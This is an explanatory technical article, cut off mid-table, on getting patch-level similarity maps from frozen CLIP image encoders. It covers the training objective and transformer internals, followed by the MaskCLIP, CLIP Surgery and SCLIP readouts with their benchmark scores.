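# Patch-level localisation from frozen contrastive image-text models

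## How CLIP produces a similarity map for an image and a phrase

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks, released by OpenAI in 2021, that score how well a picture and a text match. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the picture and the text into vectors of the same length, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. CLIP can therefore classify a picture into any set of named categories by choosing the name that scores highest with it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports that CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network.

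A single similarity score for the whole image doesn't show where the named object is. Patch-level localisation tries to find it using the same network. CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each small square, or patch, of the image through to its last layer. Comparing each patch vector with the text gives a coarse heat map. Without changes to the encoder's computation, this map is very poor, probably because of the training objective and the structure of one transformer layer. Frozen, or training-free, methods keep the pretrained weights and change only the computation at inference. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (Zhou, Loy and Dai, 2021) started this line of work with MaskCLIP, which replaces the last layer's outputs with its value vectors.

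### The training objective

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained both encoders from scratch. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N = 32{,}768$. Let $f(I_i)$ be the image encoder's vector for picture $i$ and $g(T_j)$ the text encoder's vector for caption $j$. CLIP scales both to unit length and compares every picture with every caption:

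$$u_i = \frac{f(I_i)}{\lVert f(I_i)\rVert}, \qquad t_j = \frac{g(T_j)}{\lVert g(T_j)\rVert}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{u_i^\top t_j}{\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that stretches the cosines. The contrastive loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for picture $i$ out of all $N$ captions, and the second how well it picks the right picture for caption $i$. A model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768 \approx 10.4$. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and at that cap a cosine advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, roughly 150. Small differences in cosine therefore have a large effect in CLIP, and the differences between patches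 of one picture tend to be small.

This formula depends on image $i$ only through $u_i$. The loss has no term for a region, box or patch, and the captions contain no coordinates. If the network learns to encode where things are, it does so because that helps it produce the right single vector for each image.

### Inside one transformer block

CLIP's vision transformer closely follows the design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image classification. The encoder cuts an $H \times W$ picture into squares of side $p$, which gives $n = HW/p^2$ patches. In ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of width 768, and the encoder adds a learned vector for the patch's position to form a patch token.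 The encoder then places one more learned vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token starts out identical for every picture. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks of the same structure.

Let $x_0$ be the class token and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the patch tokens as they enter a block. Layer normalisation (LN) first brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, with a learned scale and shift. Three learned matrices then produce a query, a key and a value for every token:

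$$q_i = W_q\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i), \qquad k_i = W_k\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i), \qquad v_i = W_v\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i).$$

The product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key determines how much of token $j$'s value goes to token $i$. A softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=0}^{n}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. This is ordinary query-key attention. ViT-B/16 runs it twelve times in parallel, in "heads" of width 64, and joins the results; the formulas here show one head. An output projection $W_o$ follows, and the block adds the result to what came in:

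$$y_i = x_i + W_o \sum_{j=0}^{n} a_{ij} v_j.$$

The $x_i$ on the right is the residual connection, a path on which the token's old content travels past the attention step untouched. Last comes the feed-forward layer (FFN), a two-layer network that widens each token to 3,072 numbers and brings it back to 768, with a residual connection of its own:

$$z_i = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(y_i)).$$

Information moves between tokens only in the attention step. Normalisation, projections and the feed-forward layer process each token separately, using the same weights for every token.

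After the twelfth block, the encoder normalises the class token's output $z_0$ once more and applies a final matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$, which maps it into the space that images and texts share. The result is the vector $f(I)$ in the loss. The encoder discards the other 196 outputs.

CLIP also exists in a version with a ResNet, a convolutional network, as its image encoder. Such a network ends in a grid of feature vectors (7 by 7 at 224 pixels), which an ordinary classifier would average. Radford and colleagues replaced the averaging with attention pooling. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the average $\bar{x}$ of the grid supplies a single query $\bar{q}$, each location supplies a key and a value, and the image vector is

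$$F\Big(\sum_i \operatorname{softmax}_i\big(\bar{q}^\top k_i / C\big)\, v_i\Big),$$

with $F$ a linear layer and $C$ a constant. This is very nearly what the last transformer block does for the class token. The transformer takes its query from the class token instead of the average, and it adds a residual connection and a feed-forward layer.

### From patch vectors to a map

The simplest way to get a map is to treat every patch token as if it were the class token. Take the last block's output for patch $i$, apply the same final normalisation and the same projection, and compare the result with a text embedding $t$:

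$$M_i(t) = \cos\big(W_{\text{proj}}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i),\; t\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

These numbers form a grid called the patch-text map. The readout is the choice of internal vector to project, which here is $z_i$. Most methods that improve the map change the readout.

The text usually comes from a template such as "a photo of a dog". Averaging the embeddings of many templates makes the result more stable, and *MARS-CLIP* (2026) uses the 80 templates that OpenAI wrote for ImageNet. The image grid is coarse. At 224 pixels, it has 7 by 7 cells for ViT-B/32, 14 by 14 for ViT-B/16 and 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*). Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. For finer maps, *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) slides a 448-pixel window across a larger picture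 in steps of 224 pixels and averages the scores where windows overlap. With ViT-B/16, each window has 28 by 28 cells.

From here the map has two uses, and they fail in different ways. For a heat map of one phrase, Li and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest point in the picture becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The colours then show only which patches score higher than others: a map for "giraffe" over a photograph of a kitchen will also have a bright spot somewhere. For semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class, one computes a map for each class name and picks the best-scoring class at each position,

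$$\hat{c}_i = \arg\max_c M_i(t_c).$$

A patch whose vector scores high with every text distorts the heat map but doesn't change which class scores highest at that patch. If a class name scores high on every patch, it distorts the choice of class without distorting the heat map.

### Where the training signal stops

Only the class token's output in the last block reaches the loss. For that block the two lines that matter are

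$$y_0 = x_0 + W_o \sum_{j=0}^{n} a_{0j} v_j, \qquad z_0 = y_0 + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(y_0)).$$

Patch $j$ appears here twice, through its key $k_j$ (inside the weight $a_{0j}$) and through its value $v_j$. Its query, its own attention sum and its own output appear nowhere. In terms of gradients, for every patch $j \geq 1$ in the last block,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = 0,$$

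while the gradients with respect to $k_j$ and $v_j$ are in general not zero. One could overwrite all 196 final patch outputs with noise and the loss would stay exactly the same. Yet those outputs are what the patch-text map reads.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) explain in *The Explainability Illusion* that CLIP's training shaped the last block's query matrix, output projection and feed-forward layer, as well as the final projection, only through the class token. The last block still computes an output for each patch, because it applies the same matrices to all tokens, so the similarity map also sends the 196 patch tokens through these weights. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that, because CLIP's training used only the global query in attention pooling, there is little reason to expect sensible results from a query at every location.

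The patch outputs of block 11, unlike those of block 12, receive a gradient, because block 12 computes its keys and values from them. This gradient reaches them through the class token and trains them to contribute to the image vector, but training never computes the cosine between a single patch and a caption. The same is true of ordinary image classifiers, where *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) pointed out that supervision arrives only through the class token. Since the patches are the only part of the input that varies, attention has to carry information from them to the class token.

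The final patch outputs can still be meaningful, because the residual connection carries $x_i$, which training did shape, into each $z_i$. The zero gradient implies only that training does not guarantee that these outputs are either meaningful or meaningless. A bad map is therefore poor evidence that the encoder lacks local information. The information may be present in the keys and values but get lost on the way to an output that training left unconstrained, though experiments are needed to establish whether this happens.

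### Measuring a map

Segmentation papers report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the human annotation assign to it (the intersection), divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it (the union). Suppose a picture of 100 pixels shows a cat on 20 of them and grass on 80. A method labels 30 pixels "cat", 15 of them correctly, and the other 70 "grass". For the cat, the union is $20 + 30 - 15 = 35$ pixels and the IoU is $15/35$, or 43%. For the grass, 65 pixels are correct, the union is 85 and the IoU is 76%. The mIoU is the average, about 60%, although 80% of the pixels have the correct label. Real benchmarks add up each class's pixel counts over all pictures before dividing, so a rare class counts as much as a common one in the mean.

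Mean score contrast (mSC) applies to the heat map of a single phrase. For each picture that contains the class, it is the rescaled map's average over the object's pixels minus its average over all other pixels. These differences are averaged over pictures and then over classes, giving a range of −100% to 100%. Li and colleagues use mSC, as *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) did before them, because a negative value reveals an inverted map, one that scores the background above the named object, which mIoU cannot show. For unmodified ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC 2012, Li and colleagues measured −19.86%. They also report an mIoU for their heat maps, but they compute it separately for each class already known to be in the picture, which is easier than choosing among all classes, so the two kinds of mIoU are not directly comparable.

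Pointing accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of objects for which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box annotators drew around the object. Liu and colleagues found 19.9% for the final patch outputs of ViT-B/16 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 14.0% for the larger ViT-L/14. The measure ignores every other patch, and a box usually includes some background, so a hit is weak evidence that the model has located the object. Miss rates above 80% are stronger evidence that it localises poorly.

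Nearly all the mIoU figures in this literature come from five annotated image datasets. Pascal VOC has 20 object classes. Pascal Context labels the 59 most common classes in a similar set of photographs. COCO-Stuff has 80 object classes and 91 "stuff" classes, such as grass or clouds. Cityscapes contains street scenes, and ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes. The VOC21, Context60 and COCO-Object benchmarks add a background class for everything outside the listed classes. COCO-Object keeps COCO's 80 object classes, so background is its eighty-first. VOC20 and Context59 omit the background class.

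VOC20 leaves out the pixels that belong to none of its classes, so in a photograph whose only labelled object is a dog, a method that labels every pixel "dog" gets a perfect score without locating anything. VOC21 counts those pixels as a background class, so the same method loses points. Because no single text describes everything in the background, methods need a workaround. *A Survey on Training-free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Kombol, Martinović and Šegvić, 2025) reports that some methods list typical background words such as "sky", "wall" and "road", and others separate foreground from background by visual means. Another option is a score threshold, and the choice affects the result. In the COCO-Object comparison in *CAPTOR* (2026), the baseline methods label about half of all object pixels as background.

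### How the unmodified map scores

The table gives mIoU in percent for the plain patch-text map of ViT-B/16. Both columns draw on baseline runs from earlier papers.

| Benchmark | Background class | Liu and colleagues | Kombol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC20 | no | 41.8 | 49.4 |
| Context59 | no | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | no | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Cityscapes | no | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| ADE20K | no | 2.1 | 3.1 |
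| VOC21 | yes | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| Context60 | yes | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| COCO-Object | yes | 5.5 | 8.1 |

The columns differ by one to eight points for nominally the same model and readout, presumably because of differences in resizing, windows and prompts. A one-point gain between two papers with different protocols therefore means little. The much larger drop from VOC20 to VOC21 fits the suspicion that the VOC20 figure reflects recognising what is in the picture more than locating it. Kombol and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their example pictures, where the right categories mostly appear but in the wrong places.

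COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes and no background class, is the usual benchmark. In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report 4.4 mIoU on it for the unmodified ViT-B/16, and Zhou and colleagues had earlier measured 4.3. Uniform guessing would score less than 0.6, so the map contains some signal. A segmentation network trained with full pixel-level supervision reaches 39.9 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. The larger ViT-L/14, also unmodified, scores only 2.4.

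## Keeping the value vectors and dropping attention pooling

CLIP's training shapes the value vectors of the last block but doesn't constrain the block's patch outputs, so the values are a natural place to look for local information. MaskCLIP uses them to compute its patch-level map. Zhou and colleagues turned to this method after conventional fine-tuning failed, and they derived it from the attention pooling layer at the end of CLIP's ResNet. The first draft of their paper called it DenseCLIP.

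### Moving the output layer inside the sum

Let $a_i$ be the softmax weight that attention pooling gives location $i$, so that the image vector is $F(\sum_i a_i v_i)$. Since $F$ is a linear layer, $F(v) = Wv + b$, it can act before or after the averaging with the same result:

$$F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = W\sum_i a_i v_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(W v_i + b) = \sum_i a_i\,F(v_i).$$

The bias $b$ survives this step because the weights sum to one. On the right stands an average of vectors $F(v_i)$, one per location, and each of them already has the length and the coordinates of an image embedding. The query and the keys affect only the weights. Zhou and colleagues keep the vectors $F(v_i)$, discard the weights together with the query and key layers, and compare each location with the text directly:

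$$M_i(t) = \cos\big(F(v_i),\, t\big).$$

The method keeps two layers of the pooling module, $F$ and the layer that computes the values. Each becomes a 1 by 1 convolution, which multiplies the vector at every grid position by the same matrix without mixing positions. The text embeddings, averaged over 85 prompt templates, act as a third 1 by 1 convolution with one row of weights per class. The method adds no parameters and requires no training.

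This method also accepts images of any size, though larger isn't always better. On Pascal Context, Zhou and colleagues measured 22.7 mIoU at 224 pixels, 23.0 at 336 and 21.7 at 520. They describe a trade-off in which the training resolution matches the learned position vectors but gives a small grid. Combining the predictions from all three sizes raised the score to 26.3.

The derivation above treats attention as a single head, a simplification that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. With several heads, each head $h$ has its own weights $a_i^h$ and its own slice $v_i^h$ of the value vector, and the image vector becomes

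$$\sum_h \sum_i a_i^h\, W^h v_i^h + b,$$

where $W^h$ contains the columns of $W$ that multiply that slice. One head may put nearly all its weight on a dog while another puts it on the grass. The image vector then combines some slices from the dog with other slices from the grass, and it needn't be an average of the vectors $F(v_i)$ at all. MaskCLIP joins all the slices from one location on equal terms. Training never compared that particular combination with a caption.

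### An example with two patches

Suppose the shared space has only two directions, with the text "dog" at $(1, 0)$ and the text "grass" at $(0, 1)$. A picture has two patches, one of a dog and one of grass. After the output layer, the dog patch's value is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the grass patch's value is $(0.2, 0.8)$.

If both patches spread their attention evenly, both receive the same average:

$$\tfrac12(0.9, 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.2, 0.8) = (0.55, 0.45).$$

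Averaging the value vectors removes the difference between the two patches, so both are labelled "dog" and the grass is missing from the map. Labelling each patch from its own value vector gives "dog" for the first and "grass" for the second.

This can happen even when attention is uneven. If the grass patch gives itself the weight $w$, its output is $(0.9 - 0.7w,\; 0.1 + 0.7w)$, so it is labelled "grass" only when $w$ exceeds $4/7$, or about 57%. In ViT-B/16, attention spread evenly over the 197 tokens would give each patch a weight of about 0.5% on itself.

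*SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) shows a worse failure on a real photograph. Given ten candidate labels for a picture of a flamingo standing in water, the unmodified model labelled the flamingo "water" and the water and land "flamingo". Averaging all patches equally can't cause this swap, because it gives every patch the same label. In the two-patch example, a swap requires the grass patch to take more than 43% of its output from the dog patch, and the dog patch to take more than 57% from the grass patch. Wang and colleagues also found that attention maps from very different starting points in a picture look much alike. They concluded that the fault lies in how attention arranges the features, since the features seem adequate.

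### The same readout in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, moving the output projection inside the class token's attention sum gives

$$y_0 = x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{n} a_{0j}\, W_o v_j.$$

For the transformer, the argument used for the ResNet motivates the readout but doesn't fully derive it. By that argument, the readout for patch $i$ should be $W_o v_i$, but Zhou and colleagues add the block's input back, so their readout contains $x_i + W_o v_i$. The added $x_i$ doesn't follow from the derivation, because the residual in the class token's sum is $x_0$, and $x_i$ enters that sum only through the patch's key and value. The later layer normalisation and feed-forward layer are also not linear, so we can't move them inside the sum as we can $F$.

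Later papers describe MaskCLIP in ways that keep different parts of the block. Wang and colleagues present it as identity attention, in which every token attends only to itself. Setting $a_{ii} = 1$ and all other weights to zero in the block's equations gives

$$y_i = x_i + W_o v_i, \qquad z_i = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(y_i)),$$

so identity attention, taken literally, keeps both the residual connection and the feed-forward layer. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, write instead that MaskCLIP discards the last feed-forward layer and uses the value projection. Lan and colleagues credit the removal of that layer to CLIP Surgery, the later method of Li and colleagues. According to *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024), MaskCLIP outputs the value of each patch directly, which leaves out the residual connection too.

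*CLIP-DINOiser* (Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues, 2023) follows the ResNet derivation closely in its description, dropping queries and keys and turning the value layer and the last linear layer into 1 by 1 convolutions. But Wysoczańska's code for the paper, modified from the original MaskCLIP code, adds the residual input to the projected value and then applies the feed-forward layer, exactly as in the two equations above.

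A baseline called "MaskCLIP" in a results table may therefore be any of several readouts, and the choice matters because the residual connection has a large effect on the map. Other methods also share the name. Bousselham and colleagues also list an unrelated MaskCLIP that classifies masks proposed by a separate network. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the value-only readout correctly but cites a different MaskCLIP paper, which is about a new way of training CLIP.

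### Scores and two refinements

The following mIoU figures come from experiments by Zhou and colleagues. ResNet-50x16 is a scaled-up ResNet that needs roughly sixteen times the computation of ResNet-50.

| Encoder and readout | Pascal Context | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unmodified | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP | 21.7 | 12.5 |
| ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP with key smoothing and prompt denoising | 25.5 | 14.6 |
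| ResNet-50, MaskCLIP | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-50x16, MaskCLIP | 20.3 | 13.6 |

Changing only the readout multiplies the ViT-B/16 score by 2.4 on Pascal Context and by 2.9 on COCO-Stuff. The weights and text are unchanged, so the frozen network must already have contained the extra information. On Pascal VOC, the two ResNets reach 41.5 and 50.9. The maps are still modest, since the best COCO-Stuff score in the table is little more than a third of the fully supervised network's.

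Key smoothing brings back the keys, which MaskCLIP otherwise ignores, to decide which patches should have similar predictions. Let $p_i$ be the list of class scores at patch $i$. The smoothed scores are

$$p_i' = \sum_j \frac{k_i^\top k_j}{\lVert k_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert}\; p_j.$$

Suppose the picture with the dog and the grass has a third patch, also on the dog, with the ambiguous scores $(0.45, 0.55)$. On its own it reads "grass". Let the cosine of its key be 0.9 with the key of the other dog patch and 0.2 with that of the grass patch. Its smoothed scores are then

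$$(0.45, 0.55) + 0.9\,(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2\,(0.2, 0.8) = (1.30, 0.80),$$

and it reads "dog". Key smoothing works on finished predictions, but its weights resemble those of self-self attention, which makes a similar comparison inside the attention step.

Prompt denoising shortens the list of candidate classes for each picture. It removes a class if the model's confidence in that class stays below 0.5 at every location. An ordinary photograph contains only a few of COCO-Stuff's 171 classes, so almost every candidate can only cause mistakes. Removing classes improves the decision about what is in the picture but doesn't make the patch vectors any more local, so part of the rise from 21.7 to 25.5 on Pascal Context may reflect better recognition instead of better localisation.

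Zhou and colleagues also tested the maps on corrupted Pascal VOC pictures, using eight kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Averaged over the eight kinds, ResNet-50's score falls from 41.5 mIoU on clean pictures to 30.2 at the mildest level and 8.7 at the most severe. ResNet-50x16's score falls from 50.9 to 47.8 and then to 28.0. At the mildest level, the two networks differ most on impulse noise, which corrupts scattered single pixels. It lowers ResNet-50's score by about 25 points and ResNet-50x16's by under 9.

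Zhou and colleagues expected MaskCLIP to inherit CLIP's known robustness as an image classifier. The larger network does to some extent, but the smaller one hardly does. A network may score low on a noisy picture of a dog because it fails to recognise the dog, or because it recognises the dog but puts it in the wrong place. Measuring image-level accuracy on the same corrupted pictures would help to distinguish these two causes.

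### Why Zhou and colleagues left the weights alone

The standard way to build a segmentation network in 2021 was to start from pretrained weights, add new modules and train everything on annotated pictures. Zhou and colleagues first tried this with DeepLab, a widely used segmentation network. They loaded CLIP's image encoder into its backbone and added a small network, the mapper, that turned CLIP's text embeddings into the weights of DeepLab's final classifier. In principle, a new class name would then give a new classifier without retraining. They trained on only some of the classes, and with every mapper they tried, the network did well on those classes and poorly on the rest.

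"Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP" suggests that training may have broken the match between image features and text, and lists three possible causes: the backbone differed slightly from CLIP's encoder, fine-tuning had changed its weights, and the mapper had learned only from the seen classes. MaskCLIP, the method the paper proposes, avoids all three.

In a related experiment, DeepLabv2 used CLIP's text embeddings directly as its classifier. After training on 15 Pascal VOC classes, it reached 83.4 mIoU on those classes but only 3.7 on the five it had not seen (potted plant, sheep, sofa, train and TV monitor). MaskCLIP scored 63.0 on the same five without any segmentation training. However, this DeepLabv2's backbone started from ImageNet weights, so its features were not aligned with CLIP's text embeddings before training. The result shows that 15 classes are too few to learn, from scratch,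 an alignment that extends to new class names. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroys an existing alignment, for which Zhou and colleagues report their own unsuccessful attempts and offer a plausible explanation.

MaskCLIP+ uses the maps as training labels for a second network, typically DeepLabv2, whose architecture suits segmentation better than that of CLIP's encoder. The second network learns from MaskCLIP's predictions for the first tenth of training and from its own after that. With human annotations for the seen classes, MaskCLIP+ reached 86.1 mIoU on the unseen Pascal VOC classes, compared with a previous best of 35.6. Its overall score of 88.1 almost equalled the 88.2 of a fully supervised network. Without any annotations, the gain was much smaller, from 41.5 to 58.4 with maps from ResNet-50, and Zhou and colleagues had to omit the self-training phase because the network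 drifted towards its own errors. MaskCLIP+ requires training, and its scores measure how much a second network can learn from noisy maps more than the quality of the maps.

### From a meaningful sum to meaningful parts

MaskCLIP is based on Zhou and colleagues' inference that each vector $F(v_i)$ already captures what is at its own location, in terms that correspond to words. They believe this is why the weighted sum of these vectors describes the whole picture well enough to match it with its caption. As support, they cite a caption about a baseball batter preparing to swing while an umpire watches. They argue that to match this caption with the right picture, CLIP must divide the scene into parts and align each part with a phrase.

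The algebra doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we swap the values in the two-patch picture, so that the dog patch has $(0.2, 0.8)$ and the grass patch has $(0.9, 0.1)$. With even attention the sum is still $(0.55, 0.45)$, so the image vector and its match with the caption don't change, but both patches now have the wrong label. The baseball caption doesn't rule this out either. To match it, the image vector must encode a batter and an umpire, but that information can come from any of the patches.

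Training a single set of weights on 400 million pictures does not rule out exchanged values. The sum has to come out right whether a dog appears on grass, on a sofa or alone, and this variety would leave little room for exchanged values if each value depended only on the pixels of its own patch. But in ViT-B/16 the tokens go through eleven rounds of attention before the last block computes its values, so any value can depend on any part of the picture. The earlier blocks could write a summary of the entire scene into every patch without raising the loss.

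Whether the values are local therefore has to be tested, and the rise from 9.0 to 21.7 on Pascal Context is the first substantial evidence that they are, at least partly. If every value contained the same summary of the scene, reading them separately would give every patch the same label. The result varies between models, however. At 448 pixels, Zohra and colleagues measured 35.5 mIoU on Pascal VOC for the value-only readout of ViT-B/16 but 14.8 for the larger ViT-L/14. The same algebra applies to both networks, so it can't explain this difference.

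In *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024) also tried to extract useful segmentation information from the class token, but this barely changed the scores. We would expect this if location information stays in the patches, though the class token may still contain some that they failed to extract.

Zhou and colleagues gave MaskCLIP a list of characters from the Batman stories, and it labelled Batman's jaw as James Gordon, the police commissioner, and part of the Joker's suit as the Penguin. They attribute these errors to features that several characters share, and say the method sometimes "cannot see broadly enough". A jaw on its own is weak evidence for Batman, whose mask is in other patches. The errors are consistent with each value vector describing only a fairly small area around its patch. They also show a drawback of dropping attention altogether, which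 is that no patch can use its neighbours to settle a doubtful case. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a patch restricted to itself may depend too much on low-level detail and give a noisy map.

Wysoczańska and colleagues found that much of this noise disappears when they replace each MaskCLIP feature with an average over similar patches, using similarities from DINO, a vision model trained without text. Averaging can't create a match with the right word if none of the patches has one, so its success suggests that the values within an object at least weakly match the correct label more often than the patch-by-patch map indicates.

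## Letting patches attend to similar patches

MaskCLIP reads each patch from its own value vector, so an ambiguous patch can't draw on the rest of its object. Self-self attention lets patches share information again, but mainly with patches that resemble them. It still averages value vectors, and it computes the weights by comparing one projection with itself:

$$r_i = W_r\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(r_i^\top r_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(r_i^\top r_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = W_o\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

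The matrix $W_r$ usually comes from the frozen network itself. Choosing $W_q$, $W_k$ or $W_v$ gives query-query, key-key or value-value attention.

In ordinary query-key attention, a patch's query may not match its own key or the keys of similar patches. If a single projection supplies both queries and keys, the score between patches $i$ and $j$ is $\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their projected vectors and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them. If all projected vectors have the same length, each patch scores highest with itself, and the others follow in order of similarity. The value-only readout is the extreme case, where each patch attends only to itself.

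To the earlier picture with a dog patch at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and a grass patch at $(0.2, 0.8)$, add another patch on the dog with the ambiguous value $(0.48, 0.52)$. Read on its own, it says "grass". Now let it give a weight of 0.5 to the dog patch, 0.1 to the grass patch and 0.4 to itself:

$$0.5\,(0.9, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0.2, 0.8) + 0.4\,(0.48, 0.52) \approx (0.66, 0.34).$$

The patch is now labelled "dog". If it attended only to itself and the dog patch, a 5% weight on the dog patch would be enough to produce this label. If the weights for dog and grass are swapped, however, the output is $(0.38, 0.62)$ and the wrong label leads by a wider margin. Self-self attention therefore helps only where similar projected vectors indicate that patches belong to the same object.

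In the example, the ambiguous patch also gives the dog patch more weight than it gives itself. This can happen only if the dog patch has the longer projected vector.

### CLIP Surgery's parallel path

Li and colleagues introduced value-value attention in CLIP Surgery after examining where the last block's attention goes. For each picture, they took the patch with the highest score for the named object and measured how much of its attention fell on that object. The share was large in most pictures with value-value attention, but in only a few with query-key attention. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which had no local supervision, so nothing made the query and key projections link regions with the same meaning.

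CLIP Surgery has two halves. One subtracts a response that all texts share, and the other changes the architecture. In ViT-B/16, the architecture half uses value-value attention in blocks 7 to 12. Simply replacing the attention in all these blocks works badly, since each block then receives inputs unlike those it had in training. Li and colleagues instead leave the original path running and add a parallel path that collects the new attention outputs. Let $x_i^{(b)}$ be patch $i$ as it enters block $b$ on the original path. The parallel path ends with

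$$\hat{x}_i = x_i^{(7)} + \sum_{b=7}^{12} W_o^{(b)} \sum_j a_{ij}^{(b)} v_j^{(b)},$$

where the weights $a_{ij}^{(b)}$ come from value-value attention. The usual final normalisation and projection turn $\hat{x}_i$ into a vector that we can compare with text. Every block still computes its values from the original tokens, so a change in one block doesn't disturb the next. CLIP's image-level score also stays the same.

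The parallel path has no feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues compared the class-token output of every attention and feed-forward module with the texts for objects in the picture. The last feed-forward layer's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with those texts, well below the model's average for absent classes. This is indirect evidence for omitting the layers, because it concerns the class token and the map uses patches, but an ablation on patch maps also supports omitting them.

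On Pascal VOC 2012, the complete method reverses the sign of the contrast for all five encoders tested. The table shows three of them, with scores in percent.

| Encoder | mIoU, unmodified | mIoU, CLIP Surgery | mSC, unmodified | mSC, CLIP Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 17.4 | 55.8 | −19.9 | 41.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.2 | 54.5 | −24.4 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.8 | 53.9 | −27.9 | 44.6 |

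These figures include the subtraction step. Li and colleagues tested the architecture change separately from the subtraction for ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context. Changing the attention and path alone raises mSC from −16.7 to 31.2, and the subtraction adds another 3.2 points. The architecture change thus accounts for about 94% of the improvement.

A further ablation on the same dataset shows how much each part of the architecture matters:

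- Value-value attention in the last block only gives an mSC of 29.1.
- Using it in many blocks along a single path gives −7.7, so the map is inverted again.
- The parallel path with feed-forward layers gives 32.3.
- The parallel path without them gives 34.3. This equals the complete method's score, so these runs presumably include the subtraction.

Changing just one block gives most of the gain. The starting block also matters little. On COCO, moving it anywhere between blocks 1 and 10 changed mSC by only 0.42 points.

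For ordinary segmentation, Li and colleagues leave out the subtraction, which doesn't affect which class scores highest. CLIP Surgery then reaches 29.3 mIoU on Pascal Context, 21.9 on COCO-Stuff and 31.4 on Cityscapes. When they run MaskCLIP with the same encoder and without its refinements, it reaches 22.4, 15.3 and 22.7. Sharing information between similar patches probably explains part of this difference, though CLIP Surgery also reads from six blocks.

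They also used the maps to prompt the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines an object from points a user marks. Patches scoring above 0.8 on the rescaled map became foreground points, and an equal number of the lowest-scoring patches became background points. A phrase could then replace the user's clicks, and the resulting masks had more than three times the mIoU of masks made with points from the unmodified map. Value-value attention is still used as an explanation method. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to six layers of CLIP's image encoder, but compares the patches with the output of a location encoder, a network that represents geographic positions, instead of with a text embedding.

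### How much the projection matters

SCLIP changes only the last block. Wang and colleagues add query-query and key-key attention:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\big(q_i^\top q_j/\sqrt{d}\big) + \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\big(k_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\big).$$

The weights for each patch now sum to two. Lan and colleagues point out that this roughly doubles the attention output relative to the residual connection, so SCLIP changes the strength of attention as well as its pattern. Wang and colleagues report that SCLIP averages 38.2 mIoU over eight benchmarks, compared with 30.3 for MaskCLIP and 14.1 for the unmodified model.

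Their ablations compare other projections, and other ways of making attention more local. All the mIoU figures below are for ViT-B/16.

| Attention in the last block | VOC21 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-query plus key-key (SCLIP) | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
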